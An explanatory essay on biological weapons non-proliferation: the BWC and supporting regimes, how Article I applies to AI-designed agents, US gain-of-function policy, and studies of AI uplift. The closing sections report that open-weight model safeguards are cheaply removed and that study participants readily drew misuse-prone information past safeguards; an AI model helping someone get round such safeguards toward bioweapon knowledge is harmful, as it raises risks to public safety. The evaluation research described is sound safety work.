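# Biological Weapons Non-Proliferation and the Role of AI Developers

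## The bans on biological weapons and the arrangements that support them

Biological weapons are disease-causing organisms, or poisons that organisms produce, released on purpose to harm people, animals or crops. A complete weapon also needs a way to spread the agent, according to the definition that opens *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Almost every government has renounced such weapons by treaty. Non-proliferation is the effort to keep them from reaching more states and private groups. For most of a century it concerned governments, their laboratories and their exporters, and in the 2020s it also came to concern companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that helps a medical researcher interpret an experiment or design a protein might also help a person who wants a weapon.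 Diplomats wrote the treaties long before such systems existed, and the treaties do not impose duties on AI companies or give them a formal role.

The main treaty is the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Governments also use an older ban on use, a UN Security Council resolution, an informal group of exporting countries, a UN procedure for investigating attacks, and the treaty on chemical weapons, which covers some of the same substances. They created several of these after particular failures, which explain much about their design.

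### The Geneva Protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids its parties to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, from the reference site AMPEID, notes that the Protocol left them free to develop and store such weapons. Many governments also reserved a right to use the weapons against an enemy that used them first, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to strike first with them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, bans making and keeping biological weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons.

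The treaty has fifteen articles. Seven of them carry most of the weight in any discussion of AI, and a background document by the treaty's small secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), outlines them all:

- Article I: a state party may never, in any circumstances, develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or the means of delivering them for hostile purposes. The article does not mention use, but in 1996 the states parties agreed that it rules out use too.
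- Article III: a state party may not transfer such weapons to anyone, or assist, encourage or induce others to make or acquire them.
- Article IV: each state party must take whatever measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent these activities on its own territory and wherever else it has jurisdiction or control. In most countries that means criminal law.
- Article V: states parties must consult one another, directly or through a meeting, when a problem arises over the treaty.
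- Article VI: a state party that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties must cooperate with any investigation that the Council opens.
- Article VII: states parties must support a party that asks for help, if the Security Council decides that a violation has exposed it to danger.
- Article X: states parties must facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology, and must apply the treaty in a way that does not hamper economic or technological development.

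Richard Guthrie, who reports from the treaty's meetings, described Article X in CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) as part of a bargain in which states give up biological weapons and accept controls, provided the controls do not hold back peaceful biology. Governments have long disagreed about how to balance these commitments. Some regard sanctions and refused export licences as breaches of Article X, while others answer that they cannot transfer dual-use items, which have both peaceful and hostile uses, without some power to refuse.

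Article VII is weak in a different way, because nobody has settled how a state would activate it. *The Meaning of ‘Emergency Assistance’*, published by Arms Control Law, found no procedure for doing so and no decision on whether the secretariat, the UN Secretary-General or the three depositary states (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records) should take part.

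Membership is close to universal. Comoros and Kiribati became the 188th and 189th states parties in 2025, according to CBW Events, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), gives the same total for December 2025. SIPRI counts 190, which seems to be one too many. Eight states remain outside the treaty. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed it. This list comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* (2024), minus the two countries that have since joined. Diplomats worry most about the absence of Egypt, Israel and Syria, neighbours with a history of war and suspicion over unconventional weapons, though all three have sent delegations to BWC meetings.

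### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC has no organisation to carry it out. In 2006 the states parties created a small Implementation Support Unit, which is based in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The unit supports meetings, encourages the remaining states to join, and collects the confidence-building measures (CBMs), yearly declarations in which states describe their relevant laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. In 2022 the states parties raised its staff from three to four. They fund the unit themselves, with no money from the UN's own budget.

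The BWC's four staff members have no mandate to carry out inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is carried out by a much larger body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which employs roughly 500 people. Its budget for 2026 is 82.9 million euros, including 33.2 million for verification, with 210 inspections planned at industrial sites that year (OPCW, 2025).

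Even this small unit has sometimes been short of money. In March 2017, The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* reported that the ambassadors of the three depositary states had warned their colleagues that month that the unit had only enough money to pay its staff until the end of April. Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the European Union has given over 14 million euros, mostly to train officials and build capacity in developing countries. None of this money pays for checking compliance, because the treaty has no procedure for that.

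The Soviet Union exploited this absence on the largest scale known. After signing the BWC, of which it was a depositary, the country expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes with a civilian cover. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* gives estimates of about 65 to 100 deaths. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and for years denied any link with weapons research. Other governments were suspicious, but Article V gave them only a right to ask questions, and Article VI let them complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto. Defectors supplied the first detailed account of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

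Article VI has been tested once since, in 2022, when Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories on Ukrainian soil and asked the UN Security Council to set up an investigation. Two members voted in favour, three voted against, and ten abstained. The United States and Ukraine rejected the accusation, and the episode ended without a technical finding that either side could cite.

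### The supporting arrangements

Iraq's actions led to two of the arrangements that now support the BWC. During its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons, and successive UN Secretaries-General sent experts who confirmed it. The Secretary-General's Mechanism grew out of those missions, and both the Security Council and the General Assembly had endorsed it by 1988. Any UN member state may report an alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General may then send a team to investigate. This decision does not require a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it.

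The Mechanism has no permanent inspectors. It relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance, and a team still needs the cooperation of the country where the alleged attack took place. It covers only the use of weapons, which excludes a secret programme whose weapons have not been used and an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. The missions since 1988, in Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, all concerned chemical weapons, so nobody knows how well the Mechanism would work in a disease outbreak of disputed origin, where investigators would first have to establish whether there was an attack at all.

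Its procedures also date from 1989. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states, among them China, Iran and Algeria, asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of them, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The technical case for a review is fair, because genetic sequencing has transformed how outbreaks are investigated since 1989. But a review would also reopen negotiation over the one route to an investigation that avoids the veto, and several of the states requesting the review have an interest in narrowing that route.

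The second arrangement is the Australia Group. After Iraq bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies, often legally, Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985 to coordinate their licensing. In the early 1990s the group extended its lists to pathogens, toxins and biological production equipment. Its members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They agree to require an export licence for everything on the common lists, but each government decides which licences to grant. The group has no treaty and cannot force members to comply. China and Russia do not belong to it, and many developing countries see it as a club that withholds what Article X promised them. The dispute continues, and *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, NTI (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists transfer controls among the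 most contested matters in that year's BWC talks.

Iraq's biological programme shows why trade matters. Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, under the terms that ended the Gulf War. In the 1980s it bought cultures and growth media from foreign suppliers. After the war, UN inspectors had powers that no BWC body has held, including the right to enter sites, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Records of imports that Iraq could not explain helped the inspectors get that admission. The case supports using both inspections and export records, but neither should be expected to produce quick results.

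Neither arrangement had much to do with private groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult with money, land and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan was a party to the BWC throughout, but the treaty's drafters did not have such a group in mind, and the treaty included no mechanism for detecting one.

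Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every state to deny support to non-state actors (people or groups not acting for any government) that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against these efforts and keep domestic controls over the relevant materials, including secure storage, border checks and export controls. The immediate prompt was the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's sale of nuclear weapons technology through a private network. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the resolution binds all UN members, including those outside the BWC, such as Egypt, Israel and Syria.

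A committee of the Council, helped by a small group of experts, collects reports on what each state has done. It cannot inspect, and it does not penalise states whose laws fall short. The resolution also does not define adequate controls in detail. Russia has argued for something more specific. At the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026, Russian envoy Vladimir Tarabrin again called for a separate convention against chemical and biological terrorism, according to TASS's *Russian envoy says convention to combat chemical terrorism very necessary*.

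None of these arrangements was well suited to preventing the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A panel of the US National Research Council later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had lawful access to the material, the training to handle it and a job in a defensive research programme, which the BWC permits. Export controls would not have applied to him. Resolution 1540, had it existed, would have required the United States to guard its stocks, but keeping outsiders away does little to stop someone who is authorised to use them.

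Toxins are the only biological weapons covered by a treaty with inspectors. A toxin is a poison of biological origin, and because it is also a chemical, both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban its use as a weapon. The OPCW can investigate toxin poisonings in its 193 member states. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from October 2026, the British foreign ministry (FCDO) said it was highly likely that Russia had used the toxin epibatidine to poison the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024, which Moscow denies. In the same statement, Britain supported a plan for a network of laboratories that could identify such substances. Only the BWC covers living agents, including the bacteria and viruses that spread from person to person and could do the most damage.

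### General-purpose models and biological AI tools

Two kinds of AI system matter to this regime, and they raise different problems.

Developers train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, on vast collections of text, computer code and images, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. Biology is one of thousands of subjects in the training data. Users need no scientific training to ask a question, and the model can explain a research paper, suggest why an experiment went wrong, write software to analyse data or, when it has access to other programs, carry out a series of steps on its own. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier AI developers.

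Biological AI tools learn from data such as protein sequences, molecular shapes and genomes. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on DNA from a wide range of species and can estimate the likely effect of a mutation or generate new stretches of DNA. These tools produce a structure, a score or a sequence, and users need training to know what to ask for and how to use the result. University groups and non-profit institutes build many of these tools and often release them with open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained model and run it.

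General-purpose models raise concern mainly because they could let more people attempt something that used to require years of training. The concern about biological AI tools is mainly what they could help experts achieve, because a tool that designs useful proteins could in principle help design harmful ones that do not exist in nature. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, has warned that AI could increase the danger from existing or new biological weapons, particularly in the hands of non-state actors, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. His warning covers both concerns. The attempts of Aum Shinrikyo also involved both in a way, since the cult had scientists and money but lacked sufficient skill. Neither kind of system produces anything physical, so someone must still obtain material, grow it, test it and spread it. Experiments are needed to determine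 how much advice or design helps with those steps.

A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close an account, but a research group that has released a specialist tool for download cannot see who uses it or for what. The distinction between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can operate specialist software. A user who could not run a protein-design program alone may be able to have a model run it.

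When BWC delegates met in August 2026, their chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, cited recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That November, Mariami Khotcholava of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026) that efforts to strengthen the treaty should cover a range of threats, including AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

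### Gaps that fast-moving technology exposes

The lack of inspectors is the oldest gap, and AI widens it. Biology was already hard to inspect, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and because governments fear that inspectors would take commercial or medical secrets. Design work on a computer leaves inspectors even less to see. Only the yearly CBM declarations remain, and nobody checks what they contain. As of September 2025, the record was 113 reports, from about three-fifths of the states parties, according to the Implementation Support Unit.

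People can reasonably disagree about how much the lack of inspectors has mattered so far. CBW Events grants that the BWC lacks both an institution and formal verification, but points out that biological weapons did not spread in the way many commentators had feared, and gives the treaty much of the credit. This argument has some merit, because a norm that nearly all states have accepted makes a programme politically riskier and gives officials and scientists a reason to refuse to join one. But the record is hard to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell a well-hidden programme from no programme. The Soviet programme ran for nearly two decades under the treaty before the world had a clear picture of it. A norm that deters governments, which have reputations to protect, also may not stop a cult or a lone scientist.

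Article XII requires the states parties to take new scientific developments into account when they review the treaty, which they do at Review Conferences about every five years. The ninth opened on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The next two are due in 2027 and 2032. No Review Conference has opened since the public began using such systems, so governments have had no occasion to seek the states parties' formal agreement on what AI means for the treaty. CBW Events notes that many states parties recognise that reviewing science every five years is too slow, and adds that spotting a development is easier than working out what it implies. A Working Group set up by the 2022 conference has been negotiating a standing body for scientific advice, among other measures.

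Any such body needs everyone's agreement, because BWC states parties decide by consensus and a single objection can stop a decision. Russia objected to the terms on which observers might attend the annual Meetings of States Parties, so the meetings could not adopt their rules of procedure, and since 2022 they have done little beyond the formal decisions needed to convene the next year's work. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) notes that by December 2025 delegates had not properly discussed the treaty's finances, its membership or the secretariat's annual report since the last Review Conference. The United States has also benefited from the consensus rule. In 2001 it declared that it could accept no outcome from the negotiations on a verification protocol, and the rule brought them to a halt. A serious argument for consensus is that the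 BWC cannot force a state to do anything, so a measure adopted over the objections of a major power would probably bind everyone except that power. But consensus also means that the treaty can change only as fast as its most reluctant member allows, while a new generation of AI models appears every few months.

The last gap is that the BWC, Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group's guidelines apply directly only to governments. They reach companies, universities and private individuals through national law, such as the US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, which makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon or to help a foreign state or organisation do so. This arrangement suits AI less well than it suits cultures and fermenters, which sit in one country and cross borders through customs. An AI developer may have its offices in one state and its servers in another,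 and sell to users in a hundred more. Article IV of the BWC requires each state to act within its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, but it does not specify which of those states must prevent the model from helping someone make a weapon. Where none of them has passed a suitable law, the company decides whether to do so.

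## What counts as a biological weapon

Article I of the BWC defines biological weapons for nearly every state. It bans agents and toxins only if they are "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, a rule that lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The article does not list specific diseases or poisons. For example, a laboratory can lawfully hold anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but not to make a weapon.

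### The parts of the definition

The first requirement is an agent or a toxin, and the treaty defines neither word. According to a United Nations legal note, toxins can come from chemical synthesis as well as from living things, and they harm only those exposed to them because they cannot reproduce. Article I applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it treats a toxin made in a laboratory the same as one from a plant.

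The type and quantity of an agent or toxin help to show what it is for. A few milligrams of a toxin may be enough for an experiment, whereas a tonne would be very hard to explain. Article I sets no limit in grams, and an amount that is normal for a vaccine manufacturer might be suspicious in a university department. A strain altered to defeat the standard vaccine needs a better explanation than the ordinary strain.

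The justification test causes the most trouble. Peaceful purposes include "prophylactic" ones, meaning preventing disease, and "protective" ones, such as testing masks and detectors. They also include medicine, farming and industry. Botulinum toxin, for example, is among the most poisonous substances known, but it is also a licensed drug. Raxter (2021) argued in *A Dangerous Loophole* that the words "no justification" let a state defend a suspicious holding by pointing to even a minor peaceful use. The usual answer is that international law requires states to read treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose, so a token vaccine project would not justify holding a tonne of toxin. That is probably right as law, but the BWC has no body that could rule on it.

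A separate clause of Article I bans weapons, delivery systems and other equipment designed to use agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Even an empty bomb can breach this clause. An ordinary crop sprayer does not, even though someone could misuse it, because it was not designed for hostile use.

Article I says states may not "develop" a weapon but does not mention research, and the treaty does not specify where research ends and development begins. Most of the difficulty with AI comes from this gap.

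### Why there is no list

A list of banned agents would have been simpler to apply, but it would have restricted legitimate medical research, since most agents that could serve as weapons are also studied in medicine. It would also have missed agents discovered later. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the negotiators knew that a revolution in biotechnology was coming. They therefore chose open-ended wording and provided for regular reviews of new science.

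Those reviews have repeatedly confirmed the broad reading. The *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (BWC Review Conference, 2011) declares that Article I covers all agents and toxins, "naturally or artificially created or altered", together with their components, and that it applies to all scientific developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields. The 2006 conference had already used much of this language (United Nations, 2011). States parties adopt such declarations by consensus, so lawyers give them considerable weight when interpreting the treaty. The 2022 conference, however, could not agree on the usual article-by-article review (CBW Events), so it added no new common reading of Article I.

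The definition attracted little controversy for decades. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025), a paper from a competition for young biosecurity specialists, attributes this to a lack of major technological disruption and says that this changed with synthetic biology and AI. The declarations leave little doubt that Article I covers an agent made with the help of AI, but they are much less clear about work that has not yet produced an agent.

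### Five hard cases

Suppose a scientist uses a biological AI tool to design a new poisonous protein and saves its sequence as a file. No toxin exists yet, and quantity is not a meaningful measure for a file that anyone can copy without limit. On a narrow reading, Article I does not apply, because it bans certain acts involving physical things and a sequence is information.

The broader reading relies on the verb "develop". Development comes before production, so the ban must cover some work done before any toxin exists, and design is an obvious candidate. The treaty's preamble supports this reading, since the parties wanted to "exclude completely the possibility" of biological agents being used as weapons. Alexanian and colleagues also support it with the general principle that international law applies to new technologies unless a treaty expressly excludes them. But their argument concerns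 synthetic DNA and RNA, which are physical molecules, and does not settle the status of the file. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, is more pessimistic and argues that sequence data, laboratory protocols and other digital information now move in ways that the treaty's language was not written to cover.

The broader reading is better when a government commissions the design for a weapons programme. Even then, the programme would be the breach, and the file would be evidence of it. A university could keep an identical file in its archive for drug research without breaching anything, so an inspector who found only the file could not tell whether there had been a breach.

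**Making the same toxin in small amounts for a vaccine** is lawful. There is now a physical substance of a plainly dangerous type, but the quantity is small and preventing disease is one of the purposes that Article I names. The work would become unlawful if the laboratory kept making the toxin long after the vaccine project had ended, or made far more than the project needed.

Lawyers could still argue about whether a protein with no natural counterpart is a "toxin". A summary of past agreements that the BWC's secretariat prepared for the 2022 conference includes "synthetically produced analogues" of toxins, but a wholly new protein may not be an analogue of anything. A hostile user would gain little by showing that the protein was not a toxin, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any chemical that can kill or injure through its effect on life processes, whatever its origin.

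In September 2025, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that it had used the Evo AI models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The team built about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the original training data. According to CBW Events, the chair of the BWC talks warned about AI-designed viruses in August 2026 but also saw medical opportunities in them.

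The working phages are biological agents in the ordinary sense, even though a model wrote their genomes. Article I is not limited to agents that affect humans, animals or plants, so it also covers agents that infect bacteria, which the 2011 declaration does not mention. The phages are lawful because they have a peaceful purpose. Doctors want them as an alternative to antibiotics that no longer work.

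If someone applies the same method to a virus that infects people, the genome on a computer has the same disputed status as the toxin file. But once a supplier turns the sequence into DNA, a strand that encodes part of the virus is arguably one of the "components" mentioned in the 2011 declaration. Alexanian and colleagues conclude that Article I does cover synthetic DNA and RNA. A complete virus is an agent, and whoever made it would need a peaceful justification for its type and quantity. The legal position therefore becomes clearer at each step from the computer to the laboratory, but by the last step the danger is already present.

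AI companies measure the risk from a model by asking testers to get dangerous answers out of it, a practice called red-teaming. The exercise might produce designs that look exactly like the early work of a weapons programme. These designs would still not meet the definition of a biological weapon, because no agent exists and the purpose is protective. In any case, the company answers only to national law. If it had the designs made in a laboratory to see whether they worked, it would hold real agents and would need to justify them.

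Governments have argued over a similar problem in biodefence, the work of protecting people against biological attack. In September 2001, *The New York Times* reported that the US government had secretly built and tested a small Soviet-designed bomb, without a live agent, to learn how such a weapon would behave. Officials called the project defensive. Critics answered that the clause on weapons, unlike the clause on agents, does not mention protective purposes, so a state may not build a biological bomb even to study it. The officials' best reply was that they had not designed their copy "for hostile purposes". No BWC body settled the dispute.

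Red-teaming is easier to defend than the bomb because the testers build no weapon. But the dispute shows that a protective purpose does not settle whether work is acceptable once it begins to resemble an attack. What the company does afterwards also matters, because measuring a risk is a good reason to produce a dangerous design but a much weaker reason to keep it indefinitely or publish it.

**The weights of a biological AI tool** are the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its output. They are not an agent, a toxin or a component of either, and the treaty's language of type and quantity does not fit them. The clause on weapons would not cover them even if they counted as "equipment", because it applies to equipment designed to *use* agents, such as a sprayer, and a model only helps someone to design them. A tool such as Evo 2, which biologists use for ordinary research,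 also lacks the hostile purpose that the clause requires.

The question is harder for a model that a government has trained specifically to design weapons. The weights would still fit poorly under "equipment", but training the model would be strong evidence that the government was developing weapons. No Review Conference has addressed weights, and a state that wanted certainty would have to ask the 2027 conference to do so. Article III's rules on assistance and transfer determine whether a developer breaks the law by giving the weights to someone else.

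### The American attempt to draw a line

Research done for peaceful purposes can still be dangerous. Making a virus more transmissible to prepare for a pandemic is lawful under the BWC if that purpose is genuine, even though an accident or theft could be disastrous. Specialists call such work dual-use research, and the BWC leaves its regulation mostly to national governments.

The United States Government (2026) adopted a new approach in July 2026 with its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research. The policy replaces earlier rules that depended largely on lists of agents and experiments. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by what the work might produce. There are seven outcomes:

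- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it to resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

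Besides involving one of these outcomes, the work must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in farming. The funding ban applies if the work seeks or achieves a listed outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it. If the work has only the potential to achieve one, meaning that experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood", an independent panel must first review the project and advise that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and other countermeasures.

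This test differs from the one in Article I of the BWC, which makes legality depend on why someone does the work. Under the American policy, even a researcher with the best motives loses federal funding if the likely result is dangerous enough. The policy counts a microorganism as a biological agent if it can harm any living organism, so read literally it covers the new phages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. A project to widen the range of bacteria that a phage attacks would also change its hosts, but it would probably still qualify for funding because serious harm to society is unlikely.

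The important provision for AI covers research done entirely on a computer. The policy does not prohibit building biological models, or even using them to design new agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as of concern. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make or modify an agent from the design. The toxin file, the virus genome and the weights would therefore fall outside the ban. The White House has promised only that a group of officials will monitor the field.

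There are good reasons to limit the policy to laboratory work. Such work needs premises, materials and usually a grant, so officials can see it, and a ban on computer design would affect a great deal of drug research. But the policy also lists an "information hazard" among the harms that research might cause. It evidently treats a design as something that could be dangerous before anyone builds it, though it deliberately leaves that danger mostly to others.

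The policy also has limited reach over companies because it governs only researchers and institutions that receive federal money for the life sciences, and encourages others to follow similar procedures. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. An AI company that takes no such money can continue its red-team exercises, and even commission laboratory tests, without breaching the policy, though other laws on dangerous agents would still apply.

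### Is a purpose test too vague?

The complaint that a broad definition cannot be enforced applies to both the treaty and the American policy. The American Society for Microbiology called the policy's definitions broad and its distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist who supports the policy, rejected these objections, noting that the seven categories resemble those in a 2004 expert report. He is right that the categories are not new, but the society has a point about the boundary between "substantial risk" and potential risk, because an institution that violates the policy can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026) advised institutions to prepare procedures they could defend if officials questioned their judgement. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function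 Policy* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so there was no enforcement record to judge it by.

AI has revived similar, older doubts about the treaty. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), another competition paper, argues that emerging technology is outpacing the BWC's definition and creating an "accountability vacuum", although it counts the general purpose criterion among the treaty's strengths. James Revill, a specialist in biological weapons policy, gave SIGNAL Media the standard defence, which is that the treaty can cover things that are very difficult to predict because it depends mainly on intent. Opinio Juris' *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty* (2025) makes the same case for the treaty's technologically neutral wording.

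The defence is stronger for the treaty. A list covers only what it names, and a model that designs new proteins can produce dangerous ones that have no name. A list would also have done little about the worst known violation. The Soviet Union hid its anthrax programme, even though anthrax would have been on any list. Other governments lacked access to the evidence, and a more precise definition would not have helped them get it.

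Vague rules are a more serious problem for individuals, who need to know in advance what will get them punished, and for customs officers, who cannot investigate the purpose of every parcel. Lists help in these cases, as they do in export control. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two methods. It defines chemical weapons broadly by purpose and also lists particular chemicals so that inspectors know what to check. A chemical missing from the list is still banned as a weapon. The BWC has a broad ban but no lists or inspectors. Adding a list for inspections would not weaken the ban unless governments came to treat everything outside the list as permitted.

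## How much AI helps someone seeking a biological weapon

Uplift is the added chance of success that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the resources they already have. The claim that a model "provides uplift" therefore means little unless we know who is using the model, what resources they had before, and which part of the work the claim covers. An explanation of basic laboratory technique might help a novice a great deal but be no help to a trained virologist. A state weapons programme with its own scientists would hardly need the explanation either, but a model that designs proteins might save it months of work.

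Most studies compare people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. That baseline is becoming less realistic as more people use AI. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, described tests in which open-weight models were roughly as capable as the leading commercial ones. Her team also found that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was cheap and easy. A person who already has such a model gains little from one more chatbot. But if every developer compared its new model only with those already available, each could truthfully report that its model added little help, even if the total added over several years was large. The internet-only comparison avoids this problem, so it remains useful.

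### A worked example

Suppose a project has three stages that must all succeed. An unaided person has a 0.3 chance of completing the first stage, then 0.1 for the second and 0.2 for the third. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. If an AI system doubles the chance at the second stage to 0.2, the overall chance also doubles, to 1.2 per cent, so the person would still fail almost 99 times in 100.

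These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any project of this kind. The weakest stage has the most room for improvement, because a chance of 0.1 could in principle rise tenfold, while a chance of 0.9 can hardly rise. If the person cannot obtain an essential material, the chance at that stage is zero, and advice on the other stages makes no difference.

Making more attempts can raise the chance of success as much as making better ones. Someone who fails at the middle stage may be able to try again, and ten independent tries with a 0.1 chance each give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The overall chance then rises from 0.6 to 3.9 per cent, even though the person is no more skilled. An AI system that only saved time or money on each try, and so allowed more tries, could therefore be more dangerous than one that doubled the chance of success at a single try. In practice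 the tries are not independent, because a person who misunderstands a procedure tends to repeat the mistake until somebody points it out. AI might also help by pointing out such mistakes.

The number of people who try matters in the same way. If a thousand people each had a 0.6 per cent chance of success, about six would succeed. If AI encouraged another thousand to try, about twelve would succeed. Guerra lists motivation among the barriers to an attack. She also says that nobody can easily test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on what she calls "snapshots" of particular stages.

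### Tests of knowledge and planning

The earliest studies were about planning. In a 2023 experiment, which RAND published in January 2024, participants planned a hypothetical biological attack. Some used only the internet, and others also used large language models (LLMs), which are general-purpose models that work mainly in text. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans.

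Anthropic obtained a different result with newer models. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Planning trials can show whether a model helps someone find and organise information, but not whether that person could carry out the plan, and Anthropic itself calls them imperfect proxies.

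Question-and-answer tests, or benchmarks, are cheaper and easier to repeat. The non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the best-known one in this field, the Virology Capabilities Test, in 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on questions matched to their fields. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the text-only part of this test had risen more than fourfold.

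Scores have continued to rise. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. In a separate 2026 evaluation, SecureBio reported that an unreleased model outperformed every model SecureBio had previously tested.

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calculated that they made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are good for tracking models' knowledge, because every model answers the same questions. But specialists write those questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter or recognise a wrong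 answer.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured some of that difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Yet LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them, so many users were not getting answers as good as the models could produce. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs scored only 28 per cent. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining information with potential for misuse.

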